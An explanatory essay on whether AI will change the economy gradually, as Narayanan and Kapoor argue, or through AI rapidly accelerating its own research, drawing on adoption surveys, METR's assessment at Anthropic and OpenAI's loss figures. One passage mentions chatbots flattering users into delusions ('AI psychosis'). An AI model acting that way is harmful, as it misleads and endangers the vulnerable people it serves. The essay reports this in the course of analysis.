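The spread of AI would change law firms and the legal system around them. A firm that bills by the hour loses income when its work takes less time, so it may need a new way to charge. Junior lawyers learn by doing the routine work that AI takes over first, so the firm also needs a new way to train them. Legislatures, courts and bar associations have to decide whether software may advise clients without a lawyer. Better models might make these decisions more urgent, but people would still have to make them.

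Even after all this, higher productivity may not leave people better off. In his July 2026 keynote, Narayanan observed that AI has made lawsuits easier to file, which means more work for lawyers. The 2025 guide describes legal services as a field where productivity gains feed an arms race. If both sides in a dispute file twice as many documents, their clients are no better off, even though the lawyers have become more productive.

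### Why good test scores can mislead

The bar exam is Narayanan and Kapoor's standard example of poor construct validity. A test has construct validity to the extent that it measures what people take it to measure. The bar exam tests knowledge of the law, which language models are very good at retrieving, and puts much less weight on practical skills. That may be acceptable for human candidates, who probably have some of those skills too, but that assumption doesn't hold for language models.

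Narayanan and Kapoor see the same pattern in other professions. The easier a task is to mark automatically, the less it tends to resemble the work that makes a professional valuable. Forecasts have the same problem, because forecasters need questions with clear answers. The forecasting website Metaculus, for example, defines "human-machine intelligence parity" by exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. Forecasters gave a 95% chance of parity by 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor find this unsurprising, and uninformative about whether AI will replace anybody at work. They would prefer developers to build the product and test it with professionals in realistic conditions. When the essay appeared in 2025, studies of this kind usually found modest benefits.

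A benchmark score also doesn't show how reliable a system is. Suppose an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with little supervision, completes 70% of the tasks in a benchmark. It may succeed at the same 70% every time, in which case a firm can give it those tasks and keep the rest for people. Or it may have a 30% chance of failing at any task. It would then get a task right five times in a row only 17% of the time (0.7⁵), and somebody would have to check all its work. Narayanan said none of the agent benchmarks his team looked at distinguishes between these cases. The team measured reliability directly in models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Accuracy rose steeply over that period, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

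Some of what the 2025 essay says about benchmarks has aged badly. It describes AI's effect on real software engineering as hard to measure but apparently modest, and engineers have since taken up coding agents very quickly. Narayanan's 2026 argument about software is different and better. He says that writing and debugging code was only about a third of a software engineer's work to begin with. The rest consists of deciding what to build, and then testing, delivering and maintaining it. A standard formula from computer engineering, Amdahl's law, gives the overall gain when only part of a job becomes faster:

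overall speed-up = 1 / [(1 − p) + p/s]

Here p is the share of the work that AI speeds up and s is how many times faster that share becomes. If coding is a third of the job and AI makes it ten times faster, the whole job becomes only 1.4 times faster. Even if coding took no time at all, the job would be only 1.5 times faster. This illustrates the normal technology view, in which the slow parts of a process limit its overall speed, however fast the other parts become.

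This view could fail if AI learned to do most of the planning, testing and maintenance. If that raised p to 90% in the formula, the same tenfold gain would make the whole job more than five times faster. Narayanan says that AI is not shrinking those parts of the job and may even be expanding them. He is probably right about mid-2026, but p could rise a good deal in later years.

### Neither mundane nor predictable

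Many readers have misunderstood the word "normal", although Narayanan and Kapoor apply it to electricity too. They say they would ideally have called the essay "AI as Technology", but they feared that this title would hide their disagreement with people who treat AI as an exception to history. They compare AI to the industrial revolution, which took generations to change almost everything about work.

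Narayanan and Kapoor predict the pace of change, but they don't think anyone can foresee most of the effects, because these depend on how people and technology affect each other. AI companions and "AI psychosis", a name for delusions that a flattering chatbot may feed, took most observers by surprise. Many people had predicted that AI would soon manipulate elections, but the guide said in September 2025 that this had not happened. They therefore want governments to build resilience, meaning the ability to absorb shocks that nobody has predicted.

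A good or bad month for AI companies should therefore barely change anyone's opinion of the thesis. Interest in the essay surged after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people in August 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor found this strange, because they had never said that capabilities would stop improving. They added that a breakthrough the next day shouldn't count against them either. Their position is consistent, but it means that only economic and social change could prove them wrong, and evidence of that arrives late.

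The word "normal" still bothers some readers who understand the argument. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, describes an interview in which Narayanan seemed to foresee chief executives leaving most of a company's big decisions to AI, and it questions how anyone could call such a future normal. This is a fair complaint about the title but a weaker objection to the thesis that AI will change the world gradually. Decades of gradual change can also produce something astonishing, as a factory of the 1920s would have been to a visitor from 1880.

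### "Unless and until"

In the July 2026 keynote in Seoul, Narayanan qualified his claim with "unless and until there is some future discontinuity". His example was recursive self-improvement, if it made AI's future effects look very different from its past ones.

He then argued that recursive self-improvement need not cause such a break. AI companies tend to talk as if it would almost automatically lead to humanlike AI, a transformed economy and superintelligence. Narayanan treats these as four separate developments, none of which implies any of the others. A company that announced self-improvement might have a system that tries thousands of small changes to its own design and keeps those that work, which he calls "glorified hyperparameter search". Or its system might have replaced the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of people worldwide who contribute ideas to AI. In either case,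 a new medical treatment would still need clinical trials, which often take 10 to 15 years and thousands of patients.

He thinks existing models are capable enough to transform the economy, even if nobody ever builds a better one. In his view, the remaining work is to make AI reliable, connect it to existing systems, give it access to professions' unwritten knowledge and revise the rules that forbid useful applications. He expects this to take a couple of decades, and he doesn't think laboratories will solve any of it. But laboratories can work on reliability, since his own team found that it improves from one model to the next, though slowly.

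The original essay said its argument would hold at any speed of invention. A footnote in the 2025 guide said the whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if AI achieved recursive self-improvement. By 2026 Narayanan was including this exception in the first of his three main points. Taken alone, the new wording is very hard to disprove, because it says only that AI will keep affecting society as earlier technologies did until it stops doing so. Narayanan and Kapoor have said that many readers find the thesis almost tautological. It is more useful to test the bolder claim that clinical trials, courts and company reorganisations would hold change to a pace of decades even if AI began to improve itself.

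### Adoption so far

The best evidence on AI use in the United States comes from national surveys by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, which show rapid adoption. In August 2024, about 40% of adults used generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images or code. By August 2026, 60.8% of adults aged 18 to 64 did, according to Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, which publishes the survey results.

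Use at work is much shallower. In August 2026, 40.5% of employed respondents used generative AI for their jobs, and workers used it during 5.3% of all working hours. If its users work average hours, they use it for about five hours of a 40-hour week. It saved 2.1% of all working hours, or 50 minutes a week averaged over everyone with a job. Nearly four years after the release of ChatGPT, output would be only about 2% higher even if workers put all of the saved time into producing more.

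Growth at work has also been uneven. Nordqvist (2026), in *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI*, reports that 40.7% of workers used it at work in November 2025 and 45.2% in May 2026, when AI played a part in 6.3% of working hours. In August 2026, the share of workers fell by nearly five points, and the share of hours fell too. The surveys average more than 4,000 respondents each, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the drop in workers, though summer holidays might. Use has still clearly grown since August 2024, when AI played a part in an estimated 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

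These surveys may miss some of the work that AI agents do on their own. A programmer who gives an agent a task and goes to lunch would report using AI for a few minutes, though the agent may have worked for hours. As agents take on longer tasks, hours of human use will become a poorer measure of how much work AI is doing.

Adoption varies a great deal even among people who do the same job. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, asked workers which of up to ten important tasks in their occupation they did regularly, and which of those they did with AI. They describe adoption as "widespread but shallow" because people use AI in many occupations and tasks, but in most of them fewer than half of the workers use it. Economists had earlier scored occupations by how much AI ought to affect them. Those scores explain between 5% and 53% of the differences in actual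 use between occupations, depending on the set of scores. Clerical workers use AI less than their scores would suggest, and Bick and colleagues think that privacy rules, compliance and modest technical skills may hold them back. People with a lot of freedom in how they work use it more. The differences seem to depend on the workplace as well as on what the models can do, which is roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

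AI companies' revenue is harder to interpret because it includes payments for pilot projects that customers later abandon as well as for tools that replace a department. How the companies sell is more informative. OpenAI sends engineers to work with customers such as the tractor maker John Deere, and directly with farmers, to fit AI into tasks like choosing how much pesticide to use. This suggests that the product is hard to adopt without help, and Narayanan and Kapoor see it as a sign that companies have begun to accept that adoption takes patient work.

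### The missing office jobs

Two American organisations published figures on white-collar jobs in November 2026: the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the job market, and RAISE US, a non-profit that helps workers adapt to AI. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if growth had continued on its 2005–2019 path. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers say the gap comes from employers not hiring, rather than from layoffs. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job advertisements was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average, while it hardly changed across the broader economy.

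If AI caused the whole gap, the normal technology view would seem to underestimate AI's impact over the next few years. But the researchers name other possible causes, including higher interest rates and a correction after companies overhired during the pandemic. The timing supports these other explanations, because the Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (2026) dates the decline in the main white-collar industries to late 2022, when almost no company was using generative AI. Output in those industries has kept growing, which is consistent with automation but also with firms having had more staff than they needed.

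The shortfall is about 4.5% of the white-collar jobs that the old trend would have produced. Surveys suggest that AI saves roughly 2.1% of working hours across the whole workforce. Even if employers had reduced hiring by the full amount of time saved, that rate would explain less than half of the shortfall. White-collar workers use AI more than others do and probably save more time, but few employers can have turned all the savings into smaller staffs. Some may have stopped hiring because they expect AI to do the work later, which surveys of hours saved would not measure. A reasonable guess is that AI explains part of the shortfall and perhaps a larger share of the decline in entry-level openings.

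RAISE US has its own reasons to take the threat seriously. It started with more than $500 million to spend on training and similar programmes, and its partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation (Boak, 2026, *AI is plowing through the workplace*). That is no reason to doubt the employment figures, and the researchers were careful in attributing causes.

*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a study for the asset manager Apollo, found an effect on pay but none on employment. Edlich and Slok compared 321 occupations before and after 2023 and report that real wage growth fell by 6.7% in those most exposed to AI, with the largest decline among service workers. Their measure of exposure comes from records of conversations with Anthropic's Claude, and Bick and colleagues argue that such measures are probably inaccurate. The software that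 sorts the conversations usually doesn't know the user's job, so it puts too many of them under generic headings such as editing documents. Bick and colleagues also found that workers in personal service jobs use AI least, so it is odd that AI would reduce service workers' wage growth most.

Narayanan told his audience in Seoul that AI was not replacing software engineers. He and his colleagues had looked into layoffs that companies blamed on AI, and found that each company was under financial pressure and was using AI as a convenient excuse. He also said that the employment of translators had stayed roughly stable, although AI translates almost as well as people do. The 2025 essay, however, had listed translators among the few occupations with substantial job losses. Both statements could be true of different countries or kinds of translator, but together they make translation a weak example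 for either side. In his World Bank slides, Narayanan allows for severe local damage, describing the internet as having decimated some professions while helping most others, over a few decades and with small effects on productivity.

### Has AI already spread faster than earlier technologies?

Narayanan and Kapoor object to a popular chart that shows ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in about two months, far sooner than Instagram, Spotify or Netflix. They consider the comparison unfair because a social network is of little use until a user's friends join, Spotify was at first invitation-only, and Netflix launched with a small catalogue and a subscription fee. They say the mistake is to confuse deployment, which makes a product available, with diffusion, in which people change what they do. They add that two months is too short for the difficult parts of diffusion to begin.

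The comparison with personal computers is harder to dismiss. According to Harvard University, generative AI reached about 44% of workers in a third of the time that computers took. Narayanan and Kapoor answered an earlier version of this finding by pointing out that computers were expensive and that many people use AI only occasionally. The figures on working hours support their point about occasional use. The point about price helps their case less. AI is cheap to try because people already own the computers and phones it runs on, which is a reason to expect it to spread faster than electricity did.

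*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to the essay, argues that better comparisons are social media, search engines and smartphones, which became widely used within years. It also says the surveys leave out companies that build AI directly into their systems, and probably miss the heaviest users. These are reasonable criticisms of the adoption figures. But smartphones changed people's leisure much faster than they changed how hospitals or building sites operate, so rapid adoption of AI wouldn't necessarily mean that work will be reorganised as quickly.

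Narayanan and Kapoor have accepted part of the objection. They first attributed the sense of unprecedented speed to a bias, since people tend to see the change they are living through as larger than those they have already adjusted to. They now think there is a real cause. Internet users in the 1990s had years to get used to the idea while prices fell and connections improved, whereas a new AI feature reaches everyone at once and people must immediately decide whether to use it. In their view, this has probably sped up diffusion slightly and made it feel dramatically faster.

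### Could AI do the adapting itself?

The most serious challenge to the claim that change will take decades seems to be that AI could do some of the work needed to adopt it. People had to redesign factories to use electric motors, but a capable AI system might be able to help redesign a company. It could read the manuals, connect the databases, write the missing software and train the staff. The history of earlier technologies may therefore be a poor guide to AI.

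The 2025 essay argued that people still had to build applications by hand despite general AI methods, and it cited the roughly one million lines of code that can surround a social media recommender system. *AI is Not Normal Technology* considers this argument already refuted, because AI now writes much of that kind of code, including about 90% of Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code. This does weaken one of the limits on innovation. When turning a model into a useful product mainly requires writing software, the delay is now much shorter than it was in 2025.

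Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many of the remaining obstacles lie outside the AI system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. A patient's body needs time to respond to a drug, a regulator has to answer to the public for what it approves, and a company that puts an untested system in charge of its payments is liable for the result. They add that earlier technologies have already sped up most of the steps that were easy to speed up, so the remaining bottlenecks tend to be steps that regulation or some other outside constraint keeps slow.

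This reply works well for medicine, law and transport. It is less convincing for advertising, software, customer service and much office administration, where errors usually do little damage and regulators seldom interfere. New firms could also avoid reorganisation by building their work around AI from the start, and then take customers from older rivals. Narayanan and Kapoor do expect AI's effects to arrive at different times in different sectors. If the lightly regulated sectors changed within a few years and the others took thirty, their account would be right about most of the economy but would still leave many office workers unprepared.

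*AI is Not Normal Technology* concedes that they are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035. It argues, though, that slow adoption reveals something about institutions and very little about AI. A technology that imitates thought could spread slowly at first and still end up changing human life more than electricity did. The factory example can't rule this out, because past tools did not imitate thought. But a government planning its schools and pensions for the next ten years still needs to know how quickly change will come in that time, even if larger effects come later.

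### Refusing the word

Audrey Watters, who writes critically about education technology, rejects the label for nearly the opposite reason. Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 book, *AI Snake Oil*, warned about AI that does not and cannot work as advertised. In *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, Watters (2026) asks what changed between "snake oil" and "normal". She suspects that society has grown used to AI sellers' claims, and she doesn't think that AI now works as they promise. She agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that people who predict extinction exaggerate what AI can do and ignore society's ability to respond.

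She mainly objects that "normal" makes AI sound like the next stage of a progress that nobody chose or can stop. She draws on the historian David Noble, who studied automation in American factories after the Second World War. Noble argued that scientists and engineers depend on company owners and government agencies and learn to anticipate what they want, rather than serving progress in the abstract. On this view, AI spreads through the decisions of people with power over others, and the people under them may refuse it.

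Part of this criticism is misdirected, because Watters describes normal technologies as mundane and their advance as inevitable, and Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly reject both ideas. But Watters' question about power does apply to Narayanan. He ended his argument in Seoul about the pace of change by saying that "we have agency over how AI gets deployed", yet a teacher whose school district buys an AI tutor did not decide to adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor also count on obstacles such as safety rules, professional licences and workers' objections to slow AI down, and companies that want faster sales have good reason to lobby against these.

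## Why do some experts expect AI to speed up its own development?

Narayanan forecasts gradual change, with one exception: recursive self-improvement might cause a break. People who hold the superintelligence view expect that break within a few years. AI can have fast effects on AI research unusually easily because nearly all the work happens on computers. The companies that do it also build the AI, so they can use a new model before anyone else and reorganise themselves around it without asking a regulator. Most of the obstacles that slow AI's spread through hospitals and courts hardly exist in AI research.

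### From writing code to choosing what to research

Suppose a researcher at an AI company suspects that a model would learn faster if it saw its training data in a different order. She writes the code, trains a few small models with and without the change, fixes whatever goes wrong and compares the results. Then she decides whether to try the idea on a larger model, drop it or test something else.

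AI can take over the coding first, because a computer can quickly check whether a program works. A researcher can then test several ideas in the time she used to spend on one, if she has enough computing power. Next, AI runs the experiments by starting the training runs, watching for crashes at any hour, and analysing the results. The researcher still has to judge which ideas deserve an expensive test, a skill known in the field as "research taste". If AI acquires that too, research can proceed without waiting for people. Each step speeds up the next, because AI that writes code helps to build a model that can run experiments, and that model helps to build one that can choose them.

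The AI Futures Project defines an "automated coder" as AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI to code. A "superhuman AI researcher" is a stronger system, so useful that a company would rather fire all its human researchers than employ a team of the world's best and have no AI. In *AI 2027*, the group's scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, a fictional company reaches superhuman coding in March 2027, superhuman AI research in August and superintelligence by the end of the year. The gaps are short because AI does more and more of the work between one milestone and the next.

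The group's dates have moved in both directions. By the time the scenario came out in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had moved from 2027 to 2028. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the team kept 2027 partly because it was still his most likely single year and partly because changing the story would have been annoying. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) presented a new forecasting model that put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old one had, largely because the team now expected AI to speed up research less before it could do all the coding.

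In August 2026 the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts slightly earlier. Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of anyone on the team, gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. The forecasts changed much more three months later, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now thought this milestone would probably arrive during 2027, unless somebody deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would surpass top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

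Forecasts that shift by years, first later and then earlier, deserve less trust than their precise dates suggest. But the team had a specific reason for the latest change. METR had just published an estimate of how much AI was already speeding up research at Anthropic, and the team had lowered its own estimate of that speedup in December.

### Measuring AI by the length of a task

METR's time horizon is the most widely quoted measure of whether AI can do this kind of work. METR gives the same tasks, many of them in software, to AI models and to skilled people. It defines a task's length as the average time taken by the people who succeeded at it, then fits a curve showing how a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a skilled person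 two hours. The model may need only minutes, and the figure doesn't mean that it can do half of everything people do in two hours.

The trend gets more attention than any single score. If the horizon doubles every d months, then after t months it has grown to

new horizon = old horizon × 2^(t/d)

METR originally estimated that AI models' time horizons were doubling every seven months, or growing about 3.3-fold a year. After METR added longer tasks and removed faulty ones in a 2026 revision, the analysis *METR Time Horizons* put recent growth at about tenfold a year. It forecast that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once companies could no longer raise the share of computing power they used for reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time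 of four months, or eightfold growth a year. At that rate, a time horizon of one hour would reach a 40-hour working week in about 21 months, compared with about 37 months at the original rate.

The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons themselves. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, redid the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time is steadier because an error that doubles every horizon doesn't change the growth rate. The trend could still be biased if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, because the recorded times for those tasks would then be too short.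 ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more of METR's data.

A long time horizon makes automated research more plausible, but it doesn't show that research is going faster. A company might have a model that can do programming that would take a person a week, and still wait a month for an experiment to finish. Measuring the effect on research requires data from inside AI companies.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

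METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct evidence so far that AI has begun to speed up its own development. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equal to about two and a half full-time people worked at the company from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal records of benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

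They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, that score has grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

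The confidence interval understates the uncertainty because it assumes one way of analysing the data. Other reasonable choices give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR says the lower figure may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

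In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) says he thinks the results from unreleased models don't fit the view that AI progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, without a lasting change of pace. The public models alone could support that view, he notes. Outsiders cannot test the unreleased models, so they have to rely on METR's reading of Anthropic's scores.

METR's team is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not cause the acceleration in AI progress, according to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. They guess that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, although other factors probably mattered more when it began in late 2025. They call this judgement substantially uncertain.

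Readers cannot check the 80% figure, because Anthropic removed the reasons for it. METR disclosed that the company had redacted more than half of the evidence METR's team found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year, but Anthropic also redacted the analysis of several specific bottlenecks. The redacted evidence might be stronger than the public evidence, and Mowshowitz thinks METR is hinting that it is. But METR also wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to put it all together.

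Anthropic's safety rules set a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which is met when progress runs at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reports that Anthropic told prospective investors it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, reads it as showing that Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. In METR's separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

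### What a doubling implies

Lifland and colleagues combine METR's two estimates into one number, a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI alone. Separate speed-ups multiply, so one natural way to credit AI with 80% of a doubling is to give it 80% of the exponent:

2^0.8 × 2^0.2 ≈ 1.74 × 1.15 ≈ 2

The result for AI, 1.74, agrees with the 1.7 in their post. Taking 80% of the added speed would give 1.8 instead, so the choice of method makes little difference. The inputs matter much more, since AI's part would be about 1.2 if the overall acceleration were 1.3, and about 2.4 if it were 3.

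A 1.7-fold acceleration would be about five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. It also surprised the team, whose most aggressive forecast in August had given it less than a 4% chance of happening by November. They then used several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive:

| Method | Estimated arrival |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
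| Extend the share of research tasks that Anthropic reports having automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much faster staff say AI makes them | Mid-2028 |
| Run the team's full model, keeping only the cases that match a 1.7-fold acceleration now | February 2027 |

These methods are less independent than they look, since most use figures from the same company over the same year. The full model gives the earliest date, but it had also given a very low probability to the present situation. Lifland and colleagues looked into why it had failed and reached no firm conclusion. They published quickly because they thought the matter urgent, and warned that their work might contain errors, though they doubted that any would overturn the main result.

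Cotra argues that doubling the overall pace of AI progress is more dramatic than it sounds, because AI must be speeding up the researchers themselves by much more. AI improves because companies use more computing power and because researchers find algorithms that use it better. Suppose each normally contributes one unit of progress a year. If computing power keeps growing as before, doubling the total from two units to four requires three from algorithms, so algorithms must improve three times as fast.

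Finding better algorithms takes experiments as well as researchers' work. Cotra uses a simple model from economics in which the two matter about equally:

algorithmic progress = √(research labour × computing power for experiments)

If computing power stays the same, three times the progress takes nine times the labour. Cotra estimates four to nine times, because the necessary gain in algorithms might be only twofold. She raises the estimate to about ten because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. She compares this to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside. Hiring more people could not achieve this, because ten people seldom get ten times as much done as one.

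Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about twelvefold, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to her model's estimate. The match is only weak confirmation. In May, METR (2026) had reviewed an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff and concluded that it was poor evidence about risk, because of its small sample, its framing and the difficulty of answering such questions accurately. If Cotra's model is right, ten times the research labour has produced only twice the progress, which gives some support to people who doubt an explosion.

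### OpenAI's loss record

OpenAI published evidence of a different kind on November 22. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a model learns to predict text, and developers measure its errors by a number called the loss, or log-perplexity:

loss = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n

Each p is the probability the model gave to the piece of text that actually came next. A perfect predictor would score zero. With natural logarithms, a model that always gave the right continuation a probability of one half would score 0.69.

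Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that this number is key to understanding progress in AI, because developers build most of a model's other abilities on what it learns by predicting text. He hopes that companies will use the number as a common basis for safety standards. He decided that shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify showing competitors where OpenAI stood.

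Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the loss of 13 models on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, which the company had kept out of training. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate, but about five months at the new one.

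The record is valuable because it comes from a second company and uses a measure that doesn't rely on exam questions. But it doesn't show that AI caused the change, since OpenAI may have trained much larger models or used more training data that resembles its own code. Pachocki's prediction is also about the future. He thinks an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining, like the recent one in mathematics, could conceivably come as soon as 2027.

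### Dwarkesh Patel changes his mind

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who often interviews AI researchers, expects superintelligence by 2030 and possibly as early as 2027. By superintelligence, he means AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field. Earlier in 2026, he would have said it was at least most of a decade away. He thinks AI that matches the best human AI researchers could be only a couple of months away, though it could also take a couple of years.

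Patel cites the METR assessment and the companies' own figures. At OpenAI, the researchers who used AI most increased their use of coding agents from about $1,000 a day in early summer to more than $7,000 a day by the end of August. Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" more than 26% of its AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. The OpenAI figure measures spending, which can grow without a matching gain in results. The Anthropic figure is more relevant, but it depends on what the company counts as leading.

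Patel's main argument is an analogy with mathematics. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and by the autumn of 2026 one had solved a Millennium Prize Problem in 88 hours. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that AI can prove things but has shown very little sign of asking powerful questions or opening new fields. Patel agrees but thinks this matters less for AI research. Mathematicians want to understand why something is true as well as to solve problems, while AI companies mostly want to know whether a new training method works. A system that tirelessly combines known ideas could therefore be enormously valuable to these companies even if it is of limited use to mathematicians. One AI researcher has told Patel how somebody could have invented the transformer two years earlier from existing ideas.

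The analogy with mathematics is imperfect because results in AI research take much more computing power to check. A computer can check a finished formal proof with little computation, so an AI system can make a huge number of failed attempts. Testing a training method requires training a model with it, and a method that helps a small model may not help a large one. AI research is still easier to check than medicine.

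### Where AI still falls short as a researcher

AI models still do poorly at some research tasks that call for judgement. METR's latest capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on November 20, included tasks of this kind. Models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful, as Newsroom America reports. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check an answer immediately, but it takes time to find out whether a new research direction was a good choice.

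These failures don't contradict METR's findings at Anthropic, where people still make many of the decisions and can use AI to carry them out faster. They count more against the forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Among the cases that the AI Futures Project's full model kept, AI typically already had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. METR's results make that hard to believe of the public models it tested. But companies have stronger models than the ones they release, so the results are weaker evidence about research inside the companies. The results also don't show how long AI's research taste will remain weak.

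### Computing power and real-world data

A company with a million AI researchers would still have a limited number of chips. If a project spent a fifth of its time waiting for training runs, and AI couldn't shorten that wait, Amdahl's law would limit the overall speed-up to five times. AI might raise that limit by designing smaller experiments or choosing them better. The limited supply of chips is still the main reason to doubt that more research labour brings a proportional increase in progress.

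Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that the new evidence counts against the extreme view of this limit, that extra research labour is almost useless without extra chips. Anthropic's progress roughly doubled while its training compute grew no faster than before. The evidence doesn't test the view Davidson finds more plausible, that a shortage of computing power would stop the acceleration once progress reached several times today's pace. Some algorithms may also show their value only in very large training runs, in which case AI researchers could not discover them any faster than the company could build data centres.

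A lack of real-world data is a different kind of limit. AI can practise programming by having a computer mark its answers, but it can't learn that way whether a drug is safe or how a particular hospital schedules its operations. Salvaggio's objection that gains in mathematics and code may not carry over to everything else is strongest here. The lack of such data wouldn't necessarily prevent AI from becoming superhuman at AI research, since the relevant data come from computers. But it could easily delay the next step, in which AI outdoes experts in every other field, and which Patel and the AI Futures Project both expect to follow soon.

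### A brief speed-up or an explosion?

The futurist Ramez Naam accepts that AI is already helping to improve itself and expects it to progress very fast compared with nearly any other technology. But Naam (2026) estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that this feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. Each improvement makes the next one harder to find, so companies need exponentially more resources to keep the same pace, and better AI may be needed just to stop progress from slowing.

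When Naam wrote this in September, he cited the absence of any signs of acceleration as support. The figures from METR and OpenAI have since made that point hard to defend. His main argument doesn't depend on it, because it is about whether an acceleration, once begun, would cause further acceleration. Cotra also expects ideas to get harder to find, and she says AI's help must keep growing just to maintain the new pace. She and Naam disagree about whether that help will grow fast enough.

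Suppose that the amount of computing power stays fixed and that AI does all the research. Every time AI's capability doubles, it supplies more research effort, but the next doubling also takes more effort to achieve. The time between doublings then changes as follows:

next doubling time = last doubling time × (growth in difficulty ÷ growth in effort)

In a hypothetical example, a company that used to need twelve months to double its AI's capability now needs six. If each doubling multiplies research effort by 2 and difficulty by 1.5, the next doublings take 4.5, 3.4 and 2.5 months, and they keep getting shorter until they hit some limit outside the formula. If each doubling instead multiplies effort by 1.5 and difficulty by 2, the next ones take 8, 10.7 and 14.2 months, and progress ends up slower than it was before AI began to help. A company can therefore be moving at twice its old pace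 whether its progress is about to speed up or slow down.

Whether experts predict an explosion or a brief speed-up therefore depends on how steeply they assume returns to research diminish, compared with how much useful research effort each improvement in AI adds. Progress accelerates if useful effort grows faster than the difficulty of research. If difficulty grows faster, the acceleration fades, although companies can still make progress by buying more chips. A shortage of computing power makes fading more likely, because less of the extra AI labour then turns into useful effort.

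Davidson has split the loop into parts to work out where the METR assessment should change people's minds. He now thinks a given improvement in AI adds much more research labour than he had believed. He is only slightly more confident that extra labour turns into extra research effort without more computing power, and a little more confident that extra effort produces better AI. Overall, he thinks an explosion is more likely than he did before, but says it "could still go either way". He is less convinced than the AI Futures Project.

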